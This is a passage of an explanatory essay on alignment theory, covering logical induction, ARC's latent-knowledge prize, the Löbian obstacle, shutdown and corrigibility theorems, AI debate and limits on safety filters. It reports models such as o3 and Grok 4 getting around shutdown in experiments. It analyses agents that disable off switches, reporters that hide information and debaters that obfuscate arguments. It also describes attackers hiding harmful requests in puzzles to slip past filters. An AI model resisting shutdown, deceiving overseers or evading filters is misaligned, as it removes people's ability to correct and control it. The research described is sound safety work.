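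The statistician I. J. Good discussed the difficulty in 1950, long before MIRI took it up. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule about implication until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. His proposal leaves open what to believe before then.

However, nobody had said exactly what would count as a solution, unlike with the Poincaré conjecture, where everyone knew what the question was. Researchers instead listed properties a good reasoner should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them. For example, a reasoner should give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, and should expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. It should also become certain of a general law after checking every instance. No method could have all 17 properties, because some conflict.

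### Two methods that didn't fit together

By the spring of 2016 MIRI had two partial methods whose simplest versions seemed incompatible. The first, inductive coherence, handled logical relationships, and the second learned from patterns, even in results that might arrive very late. Soares describes the second method as receiving a stream of reports such as "it is time 10¹⁹; machine 37 just halted with output 1", from which it had to learn to predict what machines that were still running would do. Standard methods do badly here. They consult many simple predictors, or experts, and give more weight to those with better records. Suppose a single fair coin flip determines whether the next thousand claims are all true or all false. If they are all true, an expert that always predicts "true" gains a thousand successes from one lucky guess, and a standard method will then predict "true" with great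 confidence. The second method avoided this mistake, but its guarantee held only when one of its experts already made the best possible predictions.

Inductive coherence didn't learn frequencies, and the method for late results didn't enforce logical relationships. Logical induction does both.

### A market that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 75% means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 75 cents. A slow deductive process outputs theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices before the proofs appear.

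Traders try to profit from bad prices. A trader is a program that issues orders each day, and it is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its holdings on a given day have one value for each way of labelling statements true or false that the theorems published by then don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Prices meet the logical induction criterion, and are called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits the market.

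A market that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would fail. A trader could buy one share a day until the proof appeared, say on day 100. By then the trader would have risked only $50, and could keep buying shares forever at a certain profit of 50 cents each.

A trader can also profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which statements are true. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two statements is true but can't prove either of them, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every possible labelling. One criterion can therefore do what both earlier methods did, because some trader can make money if prices fail to reflect a pattern or violate a logical relationship.

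Self-reference could still leave the market without a stable price. For example, the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so everyone should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by admitting only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. If such a trader buys at one price and sells at another, it must do neither at some price in between, so a stable price can always be found.

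### Betting on distant digits

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduced the subject on a mathematics blog a week after the logical induction paper appeared. Yuan began by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. A sensible person who couldn't calculate it would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%.

To show that a logical inductor will do the same, Garrabrant and colleagues need infinitely many digits that are too distant for the traders to calculate. The nth statement in their example is that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) is already far too large to write out. They don't use the nth digit because an efficient trader has time to calculate it by day n.

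Suppose the market keeps pricing these statements at 15 cents when they come up, and a trader sells one share in each. About one in ten is true, so once the deductive process has settled 1,000 of them, the trader has taken in $150 and paid out about $100. (The trader has to limit its outstanding bets, or an unlucky run of 7s could cost it more than any fixed amount.) If the price stayed at 15 cents, the profits would grow forever, as they would for a trader who bought at a constant 5 cents. The price of the nth statement on day n therefore has to approach 10 cents, long before anyone can check the digit. When the deductive process settles a digit, the price of that statement moves towards $1 or $0.

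The prices must also be logically consistent. The digit must be from 0 to 9, so if each possibility cost 9 cents, a trader could buy all ten for 90 cents and be guaranteed a dollar. The sum of the ten prices must therefore approach $1.

All this assumes that no efficient strategy can pick out positions in π where 7s are more common than elsewhere, which nobody has proved. If such a strategy existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect it.

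Logical inductors can also learn patterns that no one can prove in general. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic can't prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on any one input proves it for that input, but may take years. For large enough n, the price of "the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is close to $1 by day n, however long the nth run takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

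### What the algorithm costs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. On day n, the algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. It runs each trader under a range of budgets and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget allows. It then combines the orders into those of a single trading firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list.

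Finally, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements are true. The firm's total gain can never exceed a dollar, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. If any efficient trader could exploit these prices, the firm could too, since it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. Because the firm's gain is limited, no efficient trader can exploit them.

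The search is impractically slow. For each candidate set of prices, the algorithm checks every combination of true and false for the statements in the firm's orders, and 100 statements have about 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. They say logical inductors are not for practical use. When a reviewer of the inductive coherence paper complained about exponential running time, Soares replied that a computable method was already progress, because no computer could run the existing ideal methods at all.

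The guarantees hold only in the limit because a market fails the criterion only if some trader's profits grow without bound. A market could set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion, since its losses over that period would be large but finite.

Nobody can compute how long to wait for good prices either. Suppose you could calculate, for any statement and any price below $1, a day after which a share in the statement must stay above that price if the statement is provable. The price of an unprovable statement always settles below $1, so you would eventually find it too low after one of the calculated days. You could then find out whether any given statement is provable by checking for such low prices while searching for a proof. No program can do that for a theory strong enough to describe computer programs.

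### In what sense people solved logical uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a partial solution. They designed the algorithm to be computable and to resist efficient traders, then proved that it had ten more of the 17 properties on their list. This is good evidence for the criterion, because they didn't have to build in the ten separately. Ordinary probability theory has similar support, since many of its rules follow from the requirement that no bookmaker can devise bets that are certain to take your money. But some of the ten properties hold only after an unknown and possibly enormous delay.

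The algorithm did not fully satisfy five of the properties on the list. It doesn't assign certainty to a general law after checking every instance, because this would conflict with other properties on the list. It isn't efficient, and nobody can direct it to a question they care about, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It only weakly accounts for how a new theory can gain support from old evidence, as Einstein's did when it explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

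It isn't clear whether logical inductors reason well about impossible situations. Before 1994, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but now that the theorem is proved, any statement follows logically from that assumption. This matters for AI because an agent that runs a fixed program can take only one of its options, so to compare the others it has to ask what would follow from something false.

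Logical uncertainty was a less definite target than the Poincaré conjecture. Philosophers and statisticians outside AI safety had accepted it as a real problem for decades, but the exact criterion for solving it was published together with the algorithm that met it. Anyone who wanted a practical method still doesn't have one.

People could also accept the problem of logical uncertainty without accepting MIRI's reasons for studying it. Soares thinks the whole problem of AI is a case of logical uncertainty. In his view, an AI has to find an action that scores well on a function it can't compute, which takes the AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be as a result. A mathematician might care about how to weigh evidence for an unproved conjecture and still find this a strange way to think about machine learning.

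### What later work did with logical induction

The hardest questions that remained were about decisions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and relies on a logical inductor to estimate what each choice would bring. The inductor's prices may imply that taking the $10 would leave the agent with less than $5. The agent then always takes the $5, and because it never takes the $10, no trader can make money by correcting the error. The second obstacle is that an agent can sometimes do better by keeping to a plan it would have chosen before learning something, but logical inductors give no satisfactory way to do this when the agent has learned the result of a computation.

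People were still building on the framework ten years later. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index lists *Two Paths from Logical Induction*, a series that Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began in September 2026 with Ngo as mentor. One of its two directions starts from the fact that a logical inductor's prices for statements about its own prices become accurate. If such a predictor controls machinery that responds to its beliefs, it will learn that certain things happen whenever it expects them to. Vazquez Nuñez proposes to define those things as its actions, and also suggests that having a choice means being uncertain what you will do. If so, a logical inductor would lose its agency as it approached ideal rationality, because its uncertainty about itself fades.

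The other direction starts from the algorithm's list of traders. Traders near the top have more influence, and any order gives a valid logical inductor. Vazquez Nuñez thinks the order could represent an agent's preferences. On this reading, the agent that always takes $5 isn't making a mistake, because it prefers the $5. *Two Major Obstacles* treats the same behaviour as a failure that a good decision theory has to prevent. Researchers haven't agreed on a statement of the problem that would settle which description is right.

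Vazquez Nuñez also thinks the criterion is too demanding. Eventually, the market must price the nth digit of a number like π correctly by day n, even though a sensible reasoner with limited time might just say that each digit is equally likely. Efficient traders have enough time to calculate that digit, so the requirement is less strange than it sounds. The practical objection is stronger. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues hoped their ideas would lead to useful methods, as an earlier ideal theory of prediction had for machine learning. But Vazquez Nuñez knows of no good way to approximate a logical inductor, because the algorithm has to take every trader into account.

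### A prize for eliciting latent knowledge

ARC made the field's clearest attempt to set a public target at the end of 2021, when it published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the security cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with a camera so the picture still looks normal. The AI's internal model might represent the theft, but people watching the screen wouldn't know about it.

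One idea is to train a reporter, an extra part of the system that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that answers from the AI's own information gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ when the thief has taken the diamond and made the cameras still show it in place, which is when people most need a correct answer. ARC asked for a training method that would reliably produce the first kind of reporter.

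ARC tested proposals with a kind of game. One person suggests a training method, and another tries to describe a conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which it produces the wrong reporter. These rules made it fairly easy to agree that a proposal had failed. Success was harder to recognize, since it meant only that nobody had thought of a counterexample yet.

In January 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals submitted by mid-February. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal generally had to overcome all the counterexamples ARC had already published, and ARC could then answer with new ones. For instance, some entrants wanted to reward the reporter for answers that helped another AI. ARC replied that the reporter could still tell people what they would have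 believed anyway and hide the useful information in its choice of words.

The contest therefore paid for progress on a problem that nobody solved. It drew far more people than usually work on alignment theory, and they could all work on the same example. But ARC both wrote the problem and judged the entries, and no theorem stated what a winning method had to achieve. ARC later hoped to catch cases like the tampered camera with mechanistic anomaly detection, which also lacks a precise conjecture.

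## Whether alignment's impossibility results work like barrier results in mathematics

When ARC answered a prize entry with a counterexample, it ruled out that entry and perhaps some similar ones, whereas a barrier result rules out a whole class of methods.

### How barriers helped with P versus NP

The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every program an oracle, a device that instantly answers questions of some fixed type. They showed that P equals NP with one oracle but not with another. Most proof techniques of the time worked equally well with any oracle, so they couldn't settle the question. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a second barrier in 1994. Many proofs that a function has no small circuit use a property that most functions have,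 that no function with a small circuit has, and that a computer can test for efficiently. Such a test would also distinguish the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography, which have small circuits, from random ones. If cryptographers are right that no efficient test can do this, no "natural proof" of this kind can separate P from NP. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson added a third barrier in 2008, for techniques that combine the older ones with some algebra. These barriers don't show that the problem is unsolvable, but they let a researcher rule out a new idea if it would still work when every program had an oracle.

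People still check new proofs against the barriers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, observed that both proofs end with diagonalization, a very old technique, which should let them evade the natural proofs barrier. He couldn't yet explain how they got past an algebraic version of the oracle barrier. P versus NP was still open a few days later, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported speculation about unpublished results.

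### What a negative result rules out

Alignment researchers use the word "impossibility" for results of very different strength.

- A counterexample defeats one proposal. Stuart Armstrong's first off-switch design failed, but that didn't show that every other design would.
- A barrier defeats every method with some stated feature, such as proofs that work with any oracle.
- An impossibility proof shows that no method can reach the goal, as Turing showed for the procedure that Hilbert wanted.

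A barrier result is useful only if people might otherwise use the methods it rules out. Complexity theorists could find those methods in published proofs. Alignment's impossibility theorems are mostly about idealized agents, whereas developers build AI systems by deep learning, which adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until it performs well. A theorem's premises may not hold for such a system.

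### Why a proof-based agent rejects its own copy

MIRI wanted to know how an agent could improve itself repeatedly without losing its goals. An agent can't predict everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust that successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this problem Vingean reflection. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that the most obvious approach runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

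*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a simple puzzle. Somebody either offers a program some chocolate or shows it the source code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. A program is called good if it takes the chocolate, and so do all the successors it accepts, all the successors they accept, and so on. The chocolate stands for whatever behaviour the designer wants to preserve.

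Let T be a standard formal system for arithmetic. Program A takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y only if T proves that Y is good. If everything T proves is true, then A is good, but A still won't accept an exact copy of itself.

1. A accepts the copy only if T proves that A is good.
2. A accepts any program that T proves to be good. So to prove that A is good, T must prove, for every Y, "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good".
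3. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P. So T would have to prove that every program Y is good.
4. Some programs refuse the chocolate, and T can prove that those aren't good. T would then contradict itself.

If T is consistent, it therefore can't prove that A is good, and A rejects its copy. This is the Löbian obstacle.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Gödel showed how to write sentences that refer to themselves, so let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then P". If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and so it proves P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P". Assume that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Together, these give "if T proves S, then P", which is S. T therefore proves S, so it also proves that it proves S, and so it proves P.

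A could accept a successor that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that system sound. But each successor would have to use a weaker system than its predecessor, and the chain would eventually end.

### Ways round the Löbian obstacle

A program can accept only exact copies of itself. This works, but the program will reject a successor that differs only in an unimportant detail.

Another idea comes from game theory. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, they both cooperate. The corresponding program in the chocolate puzzle accepts Y if T proves "if I am good, then Y is good". Unfortunately, it accepts every program. If it accepted a bad program, it would itself be bad, and the "if" statement would be true by default. The statement therefore follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem T proves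 it for every Y.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* repairs this by counting steps. A program fails in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two if it accepts a successor that refuses, and so on. The repaired program takes the chocolate, and accepts Y if T proves that Y can't fail in fewer steps than the program itself can. The program can't fail in one step, so if T is sound, nothing it accepts can either. Therefore the program can't fail in two steps, and the same reasoning rules out failure in any number of steps. It also accepts its own copy, because a copy can't fail sooner than the original.

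In May 2025 James Payor worked through a solution with a different definition of a good program. He calls a program certified if it takes the chocolate and T proves that every successor it accepts is certified. The definition refers to itself only through what T proves, which Gödel's method allows. Payor's program accepts Y if T proves that Y is certified. To prove that the program is certified, T needs to prove only that "if T proves that Y is certified, then T proves that Y is certified", which is trivial. The program therefore accepts its own copy. It also accepts every successor that A accepts.

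Anyone who believes T's proofs are sound can conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate. But Payor's program still rejects some reasonable successors, such as a program that requires only a proof that a suitable proof exists. To accept such a program, T would have to prove that whenever it proves a proof exists, there is one, and Löb's theorem again prevents this. Payor called the solution brittle and specific to the puzzle, and noted that someone had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

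A more radical way to avoid the obstacle is to stop requiring proofs. Armstrong noticed that it doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and logical inductors come to trust their future beliefs in a limited sense. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to rewrite itself. Its agents use updateless decision theory, so they follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

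Their first theorem assumes that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself has the same outward behaviour as some plan in which it doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent chooses all its future actions in one calculation and never has to trust a later self that it can't predict.

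The second theorem, about an agent that chooses one action at a time, needs a further assumption. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and has to choose again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably chose red, it will choose red, though it would do better if it could rewrite itself to coordinate its choices. The theorem assumes that such situations don't arise. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable. They present both theorems as sketches, and think results of this kind are still far from giving much practical advice.

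The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that act only on proofs in a fixed formal system, T. Deep learning systems don't work like this. The obstacle would matter for one only if its developer added such a rule, for example by letting it replace its own code only after proving that the new version was safe and would follow the same rule. A critic of MIRI argued that programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for all programs, and asked why the obstacle should be expected to cause trouble in practice. A defender of the research replied that a mind that modifies itself a billion times needs extraordinary confidence in each change, since a one in a million chance of error per change would lead to about a thousand errors. This is a good reason to want proofs, but today's networks are still not proof-based agents. For theorists who study such agents,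 the obstacle has been a real barrier, because every repair has to avoid requiring T to prove its own soundness.

### Paying an agent not to mind its off switch

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out four requirements for a corrigible agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates them. The agent should:

- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
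- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

Utility indifference was their main candidate. Suppose the agent scores 10 if it continues its work and 1 if somebody presses a button and it shuts down. With a 50% chance of a press, the agent expects 5.5, so it would sacrifice up to 4.5 to disable the button. The designer therefore adds 9 to the agent's score whenever somebody presses the button. Shutting down is now worth 10, the same as continuing, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. It will still obey the button. If ignoring a press would have scored 0, it now scores 9, which is less than the 10 for shutting down.

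The agent's compensation for a button press has to change with its plans. If the agent finds a way to score 12 by continuing, compensation of 9 is too small, and the agent again has an incentive to protect itself. So the designer recalculates the compensation for every plan, so that the agent scores the same whether or not the button is pressed. But then each plan is worth what it would be worth if nobody pressed the button, and the agent plans as though nobody will. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 0.1, the agent leaves it broken. If the agent needs a helper, and building one that obeys the button would lower its score slightly more than building one that ignores the button, it builds the one that ignores the button.

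The agent may even have an incentive to get itself shut down. Suppose its project is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0, so its expected utility is 10. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, the button stays unpressed only when the project succeeds, so the unpressed case is worth 20. The utility added for shutdown is recalculated to match, so the pressed case is worth 20 too. The plan therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 10 to 20, although it gets the agent shut down half the time.

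Utility indifference therefore meets part of the first requirement and little of the others. Two years later, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considered the method in a related setting and left open the search for a satisfactory version. These results are counterexamples to particular designs, so a better design may still exist.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to show how general the difficulty is. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the formal model, the agent can leave the button alone, or raise or lower the chance of a press. As Thorstad explains, the first theorem has six premises:

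- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it likes more.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
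- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, except for what happens as a result.

According to the theorem, if such an agent prefers what it expects to get when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what it expects to get when somebody does, it will try to cause one. So it leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

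Thornley's second theorem shows why that is hard to arrange for an agent with complete preferences, meaning one that, for any two outcomes, either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose such an agent is indifferent between stopping now with one coin and continuing with three. If it likes coins, it must prefer continuing with four to stopping with one. So it can be indifferent only when the values match exactly, and an agent that cares enough about coins to be useful will often have a preference about the button. The third theorem shows that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will give up now to control the button.

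Designers learned from these theorems which premise to drop. Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which compare two futures only if the futures are equally long. Such an agent can prefer four coins to three in a long future without preferring either to one coin in a short future. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, used deep reinforcement learning to train agents in small grid games. The agents could collect coins and press a button to delay their shutdown. They learned to choose randomly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

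Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. Suppose a short game contains one coin and a long one contains 100. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets 100, while an agent that chooses at random averages 50.5. Thorstad compares the random agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that paying affects whether they go to jail.

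Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's model includes the request that usually comes before a shutdown. Thorstad's dog, for example, would prefer to eat the disgusting thing in its mouth, but drops it when asked. People probably wouldn't urgently ask an AI to shut down without a reason, so an AI that receives such a request may now expect a catastrophe if it continues. The request also gives an AI that cares about people's wishes a reason not to tamper with the button, which contradicts the sixth premise. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad replies that this training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise be willing to ignore the warning and cause a catastrophe, and that Thornley's argument doesn't show that it would be.

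The idea that a request gives an AI information comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the AI is unsure what people want and learns from what they do. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to a person, who knows which it is. The expected value is −5 if the AI acts and 0 if it switches itself off. If it lets the person decide, the expected value is 5, because the person will stop only the bad action. The AI therefore has a reason to let the person control the off switch.

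But suppose a programming error makes the AI certain that the action is worth 10. It then has nothing to learn from the person, and if it thinks people sometimes press switches by mistake, it will want to disable the switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives examples of such failures and argues that the theorems about CIRL depend on extremely precise programming and can't replace a working shutdown button. This weakens Thorstad's reply for AIs with badly mistaken beliefs about what people want, which are the ones people would most need to stop.

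*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines an AI that is unsure what people want with incomplete preferences and utilities in which no amount of one good can outweigh another. Researchers also disagree about the goal. *Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is at least zero. Thorstad drops Thornley's rule against causing a shutdown because people might want a dangerous agent to encourage shutdown. An agent that asks to be shut down before it does harm would fail Thornley's test but could pass Thorstad's.

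*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a result that is stronger in one respect, because it covers every reward function of a certain kind. The result concerns agents that maximize a single stream of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent can switch itself off and receive zero reward forever, or rewire its reward to receive more than twice the usual maximum at every later step. No single reward function can make such agents meet all the paper's corrigibility criteria in every environment with these options. The paper's alternative is to give the agent several separate values in a strict order of priority. The proof relies heavily on the rewiring option, which gives a strong incentive to an agent that maximizes only the reward it receives. Developers often train neural networks with rewards, but the resulting networks don't necessarily try to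 maximize reward.

### Whether trained models resist shutdown

Thornley's premises are about an agent's preferences, so they could be true of a neural network, but nobody has shown that current models have preferences as orderly as the premises require.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to reason about training directly. They consider an agent in a new situation where it can shut itself down or move to states that it can return to indefinitely. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those other states gives a function that favours continuing, provided the agent is patient enough. Neither state appeared in training, so both functions fit the training equally well. The swap works with every such state, so there are many reward functions that favour continuing for each one that favours shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár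 assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any function that fits its training, and conclude that it will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but finds the assumption implausible. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. The theorem is meant to apply to trained agents, but it assumes that training teaches them nothing about situations they haven't seen, whereas neural networks do generalize, though imperfectly.

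Experiments on older models gave mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models mathematics problems, then warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they added that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

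An agent with a fixed preference for continuing wouldn't change its behaviour so much in response to clearer wording. Most of these models seem to have been trying to finish a task under unclear instructions. But no model in the experiment could cause serious harm by continuing, so this is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do in a dangerous situation.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal goals

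People would have less need to correct an AI that already knew what they wanted. But Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an AI can't work this out just by watching them.

Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or not care and move out of habit. All three explanations can predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner paired with that goal produces that behaviour, even if the planner ignores the goal. Watching more games can't show which explanation is right, because all three can fit every game.

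Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this sort of problem, can't be relied on either. If we reverse the goal in the correct explanation and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever goal it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the explanation is hardly any longer. It can be even simpler to say that the person wants to do exactly what they do and always succeeds. That explanation fits everyone perfectly, but it implies that nobody has ever made a mistake.

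An observer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which don't follow from observation. One could assume that people usually choose what they prefer, that they regret their mistakes, or that they are often right when they say what they want. Chatbot developers make such an assumption when they ask people to compare pairs of answers. In a standard model, people choose an answer that is one point better about 73% of the time. With that assumption, enough comparisons determine the difference in score between any two answers. But a model in which people choose an answer that is one point worse about 73% of the time would fit the same comparisons equally well, with every score reversed. Developers rightly ignore the second model because they know that people usually choose the better answer, although the comparisons can't prove it.

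This result applies to deep learning systems because it doesn't depend on how the observer or the person being observed works. The same problem arises when a network is used to infer people's goals from their behaviour and when people use tests to infer a network's goals. People can also look inside the network, but they still have to assume which of its internal quantities represent goals.

The theorem is a real barrier, because it rules out every method that relies on behaviour alone and shows that a better method has to add assumptions. It doesn't show that AI can't learn human values. Reasonable assumptions are easy to state, but they may be wrong in important cases. For example, if people prefer flattering answers because they don't notice the flattery, the standard model will infer that they value flattery.

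### How one obstacle changed debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei gave a complexity-theoretic argument for debate in 2018. A judge with limited time can check a short proof from one adviser, and so can settle problems in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists think PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes deciding who should win from a given position in generalized versions of many board games. An argument with two branches at each of 50 steps has about a million billion endpoints, but a debate follows a single path and the judge examines only its endpoint.

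The debaters, however, may need to know the whole tree to choose the right path. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that this caused what they called the obfuscated arguments problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could divide a false claim into many plausible parts without knowing which part was wrong. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false but also be unable to find the mistake.

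Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find the factors of a number that large on an ordinary computer. The honest debater therefore doesn't know which range to dispute, and a random choice will usually be wrong. The judge could run the quick test without the debaters here, but many claims have no such test.

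Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate (2025) to deal with this. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover can then challenge one probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that part.

In the example, the estimator could say that each of the thousand ranges has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is, it can't find an estimate worth challenging. And if the thousand smaller claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37%, too low for the judge to accept the whole claim.

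Small doubts could hurt an honest prover in the same way, so the guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Under this assumption, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. Nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments, and a long proof in which every step is essential doesn't look stable.

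Of the obstacles in alignment theory, the obfuscated arguments problem has shaped later work in the way most similar to a barrier in complexity theory. It began as an observation about people, and nobody has proved that it defeats every form of debate. But it defeats many protocols that divide a claim into parts, and it gave designers the requirement that an honest debater must not need far more computation than a dishonest one. A theorem based on this requirement could apply to neural networks because it limits the debaters' computation, not their design. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the strategies it describes, or that human judges will correctly answer the simple questions at the end of a debate.

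### Limits on filters and feedback

Some of the strongest recent results concern systems companies already use. Developers often put a small filter that uses little computation in front of a large model to block dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some language models no efficient filter of this kind can work. An attacker hides a dangerous request inside a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computation to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless one.

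Like the natural proofs barrier, this result depends on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption. Defenses are still possible, because a filter with as much computing power as the model could also solve the puzzle, and the model itself could refuse the request. The theorem shows only that some models are vulnerable in this way, but developers have reason to take it seriously because models trained by deep learning can follow complicated instructions and solve puzzles.

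*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also considers filters with limited computing power, and adds a second limitation. A language model gives each possible next word some probability, and further training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making any of them impossible. "Support-preserving" refers to training of this kind. How much this limitation matters depends on how large the remaining probability is. If a model gave a billion answers a day and each had a one in a million billion chance of being disastrous, the average wait for a disaster would be more than 2,000 years. The danger is greater if an attacker can find a prompt that makes the harmful answer likely.

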